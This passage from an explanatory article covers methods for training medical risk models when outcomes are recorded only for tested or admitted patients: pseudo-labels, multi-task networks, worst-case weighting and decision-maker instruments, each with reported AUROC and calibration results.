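The measured gain was small. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.60 for a model that counted untested women as healthy, both among tested women and among untested women who returned for a later visit. Among the returning women, however, the fifth with the highest predicted risk had 2.5 times as many cancers as the fifth with the lowest, whichever model made the predictions.

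There is better evidence that the model detected some hidden risk. The researchers withheld family history of breast cancer from the model, but women with the highest inferred hidden risk were still about twice as likely to have that history as women with the lowest. The results also changed little when the researchers assumed 50% more or 50% fewer cancers among untested women.

The constraint is harder to use for the Boston data because, although hospitals can find prevalence figures for many diseases, no such figure exists for the share of emergency patients who would die in hospital if doctors admitted everyone.

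### Filling in the missing labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, replace missing test results with a model's own estimates.

1. Train a model of the disease on tested patients.
2. Train another model to predict who gets tested, using patients' inputs and their group, such as race.
3. Keep the real results for tested patients and give each untested patient the disease model's probability as a provisional label, or pseudo-label.
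4. Retrain the disease model on everyone, with a penalty that lowers the predicted risk of untested patients. The penalty is stronger for patients whom doctors would usually test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the penalty disappears and the initial guess does not change. The method also assumes that the recorded inputs are enough to predict the disease. For the 1,000 patients with identical records, the pseudo-labels would start at 5.8%, and the data would provide no basis for lowering them to the correct 1.3% for those who went home.

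Chang and Wiens evaluated the method in a simulation where doctors tested a quarter of patients. They repeated the simulation with different relationships between the inputs and the disease.

| Training method | Median AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.787 | 0.768 |

Pseudo-labels therefore lowered typical performance slightly but protected against the worst cases. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median of only 0.657.

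Another experiment used hospital data on 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. It treated the recorded sepsis labels as true, then hid many of them using artificial testing rules. Training with pseudo-labels gave a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next-best method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels. A model trained only on the remaining labels from one racial group had a median AUROC of 0.342, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the hidden labels had led it to rank patients with sepsis below those without it more often than not.

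The published formula in effect counts each positive test result twice. If doctors tested everyone, a patient with a true risk of 5% would get a prediction of 9.5%. This doesn't change the order of patients, which Chang and Wiens wanted to improve, but a hospital would have to rescale the predictions before using them as risks.

Pseudo-labels can also come from people. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* trained neural networks using experts' estimates for cardiac-arrest patients whose recovery nobody could observe, but this gave worse probabilities for patients with known outcomes.

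### Training on several outcomes

A neural network can share most of its calculations between outcomes and still produce a separate score for each. This avoids using a death score to predict intensive care, because the network learns a separate ranking for intensive care from recorded admissions.

Training one network to predict both outcomes seems to add little accuracy. In *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, a joint network for emergency admissions had an AUROC of 0.914 for death and 0.703 for length of stay, while separate gradient-boosting models reached 0.924 and 0.716. The researchers had to weight length of stay ten times as heavily as death in training, because otherwise the network predicted it less well.

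*Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications* compares one network that predicts nine complications with nine networks that each predict one. Using only data collected during the operation, the joint network was better at predicting sepsis (0.80 against 0.78) and blood clots in the veins (0.74 against 0.71). With all the available data, none of the differences was statistically significant. The joint network was quicker to train, which may be the main reason to use one.

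Joint training on several outcomes doesn't supply the missing ones. The model still learns to predict death only from admitted patients, unless the calculations it shares across outcomes also capture something useful from those recorded for everyone.

Another approach treats several recorded outcomes as imperfect measures of one quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) combines several health measures into an estimate of "true health" and uses it in place of medical costs. This substantially reduced the difference in risk scores between groups of equally healthy people. The method works only if the errors in the measures are largely unrelated. If poor access to care reduces a patient's costs, diagnoses and tests, the combined measure will make that patient look too healthy.

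### Changing the order or only the probabilities

In Schubert and colleagues' ECG simulation, inverse-probability weighting corrected the ranking of patients only when the weights used the hidden cue. Training on detectable disease alone also corrected the ranking. Weights based only on the model's own inputs can still help a simple model, such as a straight line, by improving its fit where outcomes are scarce.

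Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, keep the weights but allow for errors in them. They study how to prioritise people for scarce help, such as housing, when records show what happens without help only for people who received none. A researcher first chooses how far hidden information could have shifted each person's odds of receiving help. The method then finds the risk score that fits best under the worst-case weights within that range. The weighted group must resemble the whole population in its recorded characteristics. The method also assumes that decision-makers' extra information did not, on average, make their choices worse.

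The method was tested on 15 public datasets in which outcomes were hidden for the test. In one version, the odds of receiving help differed 20-fold between two people with the same record but different outcomes.

| Training method | Calibration error | Rank correlation with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes known | 0.050 | 0.878 |
| Ordinary weights | 0.201 | 0.582 |
| Worst-case weights | 0.145 | 0.613 |

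Worst-case weights removed over a third of the extra calibration error but recovered only about a tenth of the lost rank correlation. When there was no hidden information, the same setting made both measures worse, raising the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.117 and lowering the rank correlation from 0.787 to 0.751.

| Method | Can it correct the order of patients? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
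| Rescaling predictions | No | Some recorded outcomes from the patients of interest |
| Ordinary weights | Only if the weights include the hidden cue or the model is too simple | A record of whatever guided doctors |
| Worst-case weights | Slightly, in tests so far | A realistic limit on hidden influences |
| Pseudo-labels | Yes, if no hidden cue matters | Some tested patients of every kind |
| Prevalence constraint | Yes, if testing rates differ between kinds of patient | A reliable figure for the whole population |
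| Funnel model | Yes, but it moves the order towards doctors' own | Doctors who judge risk well and act on little else |
| A separate score for each outcome | Yes | Recorded values of the new outcome |
| A target the inputs can reveal | Yes, but the probabilities leave out other cases | Labels that separate the types of disease |

Differences between doctors can reduce the effect of a hidden cue even when nobody knows what the cue was. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, which affects whether an outcome is recorded but is otherwise unrelated to that outcome. Suppose a more cautious doctor saw the same 1,000 patients with identical records and admitted all of the clammy ones and 90% of the rest. About 3.0% of the admitted patients would die, compared with a true risk of 2.8% for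 the whole group and 5.8% in the original doctor's data. A model trained on the cautious doctor's patients would be nearly right for this group without any record of who looked clammy, provided that patients were assigned to doctors at random.
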